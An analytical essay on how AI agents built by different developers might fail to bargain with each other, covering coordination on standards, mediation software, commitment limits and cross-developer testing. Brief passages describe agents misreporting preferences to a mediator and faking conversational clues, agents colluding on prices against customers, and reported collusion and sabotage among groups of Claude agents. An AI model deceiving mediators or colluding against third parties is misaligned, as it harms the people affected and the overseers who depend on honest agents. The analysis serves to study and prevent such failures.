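In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited research on large populations of agents deployed by different actors. It sought realistic test environments (such as virtual marketplaces), studies of how agent networks fail, stress tests of protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor deployed agents. The Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* calls for incentive schemes that resist gaming and ways for agents to check each other without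 a central authority.

These programmes mostly pay for technical work. Under its 2025 grant guidelines, the foundation funds "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI", which means helping AI developers cooperate with each other. But preventing some bargaining failures may require that kind of help.

### Why developers might have to coordinate first

A system learns to bargain well with the opponents it meets in training, and stefan.torges points out that another developer's system may not resemble them. People raised in different cultures also bargain differently. In a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while Western students usually averaged 42% to 48%. Most studies find less cooperation between people from different cultures than between people from the same one, but distrust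 of strangers could explain that as well as different bargaining habits could.

If developers leave their systems to choose a bargaining rule, the systems will face another bargaining problem, because different rules favour different sides. Developers face the same choice, but they know less about whom each rule will favour. Suppose two developers each expect their agents to be in A's position in half of all negotiations and in B's position in the other half. The table shows what each developer would get under the four main rules if it measures its gains in both positions in the same currency.

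| Rule | Gain in A's position | Gain in B's position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 14.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Egalitarian | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Utilitarian | 24 | 0 | 12 |

Both developers would prefer the utilitarian rule, so they would agree on it. But if one expected to be in B's position 80% of the time, it would prefer the egalitarian rule, which would give it 8 on average rather than 4.8. Its rival would still prefer the utilitarian rule.

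Torges also expects human negotiators to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share. That should make an early agreement easier.

However, the advantage of ignorance may have shrunk since this argument was made in 2021, because developers can now measure how well their models bargain. The Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's Project Swap, telling an agent to be ruthless improved its results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading it from Haiku to Opus improved them six times as much. A developer with the strongest negotiator might therefore prefer haggling to any fixed rule.

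### The developers' own bargaining problem

In a simple model, stefan.torges treats the developers' choice as a version of the concert problem. Suppose that each developer has its own bargaining standard. If both adopt the same one, its creator gains 3 and the other developer gains 2. If they adopt incompatible standards, neither gains anything. The outcome then depends on timing:

- If one developer moves first and the other can see its choice, the second adopts the same standard, because 2 is better than nothing.
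- If the race is close, both may lock in their choices before seeing what the other has done, and the standards may clash.
- If both keep releasing new versions, they can correct a clash, but each has a reason to hold out. Rejecting the other's standard for one release costs a developer 2, and gains it 1 in every later release if the other then gives in.

Torges concludes that coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may be powerful enough not to need an agreement. Once developers use the same standard, none should want to leave it, so the agreement needs little enforcement. This seems too optimistic if the agents are flexible, because a developer could then gain by secretly training a tougher agent that the others would concede to.

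Developers could avoid bargaining failure between their AI systems by building a single system together. Torges thinks this would be better for the world, but knows of no case in which organisations merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Countries did build CERN and the International Space Station together, but mainly to share costs and expertise. The developers of a joint system would still have to bargain over its goals.

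### What a shared standard would have to settle

A developer can't directly write Nash's rule into a neural network, because the network's bargaining behavior is implicit in everything it has learned. Torges suggests developers could instead share training environments, instructions for the people who give agents feedback, or written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also agree on a procedure for combining two agents' descriptions of a dispute.

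A standard would have to define the disagreement point as well as the bargaining rule. Otherwise, agents could still disagree about, for example, whether an expired schedule counts as the disagreement point.

The best evidence for shared standards comes from experiments by Stastny and colleagues, in which separately trained agents with the same welfare function did almost as well with each other as with their training partners. But nobody has shown that two companies could give large language models the same bargaining principle and have both models follow it under pressure.

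Any standard also favours some parties over others. A would lose 2.4 hours if developers chose Nash's rule over Kalai–Smorodinsky, and companies that entered the field after the talks would have had no say in the rule. Torges suggests negotiating in an established forum, such as the standards bodies IEEE and ISO, where a developer that loses on one issue can get something in return on another.

A developer that doesn't want to wait for an agreement could make its own agents accept several norms. This would prevent many clashes, but a rigid opponent could always get the norm it preferred. An agent that accepted every offer would never cause an impasse, but developers probably wouldn't want one.

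### Software that proposes the deal

Mediation software could help when agents can't find a good deal or won't tell each other what they want. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) describe a program that proposes a utility for each side, close to Nash's solution, without first being told every possible deal. On their measure of efficiency, it scored 99% on artificial problems, and 89% and 54% on two sets of problems taken from human negotiations. It never gave either side less than its outside option. But the agents would still have to find a division of the goods that matches the proposed utilities, and the closest one may be worse.

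*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) presents another program, which infers what each side wants from that side's reports and from the conversation. It defines fairness differently. It limits the gap between the two sides' utilities and tries to give each a reference share, which can reduce total welfare by up to 3% compared with Nash's solution. The two programs have the same lead author but could recommend different deals, so A and B could disagree about which program to use.

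Agents might also lie to the mediator. Singh tested the second program with misreported preferences and found that it could use informative clues in the conversation. An agent that learned which clues mattered could fake those too. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also still applies to any mediator that has to rely on what the agents choose to tell it.

There is still some reason for optimism about mediators. In the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a mediator that knew everyone's exact values came close to the largest possible gain. Compulsory conciliation also reduced strikes in Canada.

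An auction is another way to avoid direct haggling. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions for dividing resources fairly among agents. Suppose the cluster's owner gave A and B equal budgets that they could spend only on cluster hours. Each would spend everything and get 12 hours, the same as under Nash's solution. If A's budget were twice B's, A would get 16. The agents wouldn't need to agree on a principle of fairness, but only because the owner had already applied one when setting the budgets.

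### Secrets, threats and cheaper conflicts

Verified disclosure would deal with private information more directly, but agents would need a way to prove their claims without exposing their weaknesses. It may be safer to give the information to a mediator than to the opponent, since most models in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions did worse when they knew each other's exact values.

To prevent hasty commitments, developers could forbid an agent to lock in a demand before it has exchanged offers, while still allowing it to bind itself to a signed deal. They couldn't remove its ability to make commitments altogether, because honest promises depend on that ability too. The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure the abilities AI systems could use for coercion, and it notes that some of these abilities also make commitments more credible.

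The limit would have to apply to both sides, and each would have to be able to check that the other was following it. Otherwise, a developer that broke the limit could get the larger share by committing first. A waiting period alone may not be enough. Cooling-off periods didn't reduce strikes in Canada, although a strike threat differs in many ways from a commitment written into software.

Some clashes may happen anyway, and safe Pareto improvements would make them less damaging. The parties agree in advance to change how they would carry out a conflict, so that neither does worse than it would have otherwise. For example, two countries could make the same demands as before but settle any clash with a lottery like Powell's instead of a war. They would have to choose between this improvement and others that might favour one of them, and each would need confidence that the other wouldn't demand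 more because conflict had become less harmful.

### Testing different developers' models together

Developers could find and fix incompatible habits before release if different laboratories' systems met in tournaments or shared training environments, as stefan.torges proposes. A contest held at a 2023 machine-learning conference, with a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including in bargaining. It received 672 submissions from 117 teams. The contest shows that such tests are practical, but its agents played in simulated worlds designed for reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how commercial language models would do.

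A useful test would measure lost surplus as well as the share of talks that end in a deal. Suppose two models hold 100 negotiations, and the best deal in each is worth $20 to them combined. They fail to agree in ten and reach a deal worth $19 in each of the others. Their deal rate is 90%, but they lose $290 of a possible $2,000, or 14.5%.

Testers should also pair each model with copies of itself. If mixed pairs lose 14.5% and copies lose 14%, the models are probably poor negotiators in general. If copies lose only 2%, the models are more likely to be incompatible. Each developer should write its own model's instructions, as it would in a real negotiation.

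A developer could score very well on bargaining tests by training its agent to accept any offer, so testers should also publish how the gains were split. Torges warns that requiring new systems to pass tests against existing ones could encourage developers to release early, because later developers would have to adapt to whichever system came first.

### When a good deal harms someone else

All these remedies help the bargaining agents, but sometimes an impasse is better for everyone else. If two companies' pricing agents agree to stop undercutting each other, each company might gain $3 million while their customers lose $8 million. A test that counted only the agents' surplus would record a gain of $6 million. Anthropic found collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in its experiments with groups of Claude agents, so developers can't assume that agents will cooperate only in harmless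 ways.

This isn't a good reason to leave agents incompatible, because the same incompatibility could prevent a peace settlement. But it means standards and mediators need rules about which deals to refuse. When testers can identify the people affected by a deal, they can include them in their calculations.

### What developers are doing now

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was privately asking law firms how agents should negotiate for their users. According to Colliander, the company wanted to know how lawyers fight for a client while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

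One idea was for the user to sign a document stating the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. This could prevent misunderstandings between the user and the agent. But if the other side could read the document, the user could also use it to make a hard commitment, by including a rule that sets a high minimum share.

The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. Norms that only Claude follows wouldn't prevent a clash with another company's agent. If Anthropic published them, other developers could adopt them or at least prepare for them, though Anthropic would have a first-mover advantage.

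Anthropic's Project Swap researchers also compared AI agents with human representatives, as Colliander describes. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such an exam would protect the client, but two certified agents could still deadlock unless the exam also included bargaining against other developers' models.
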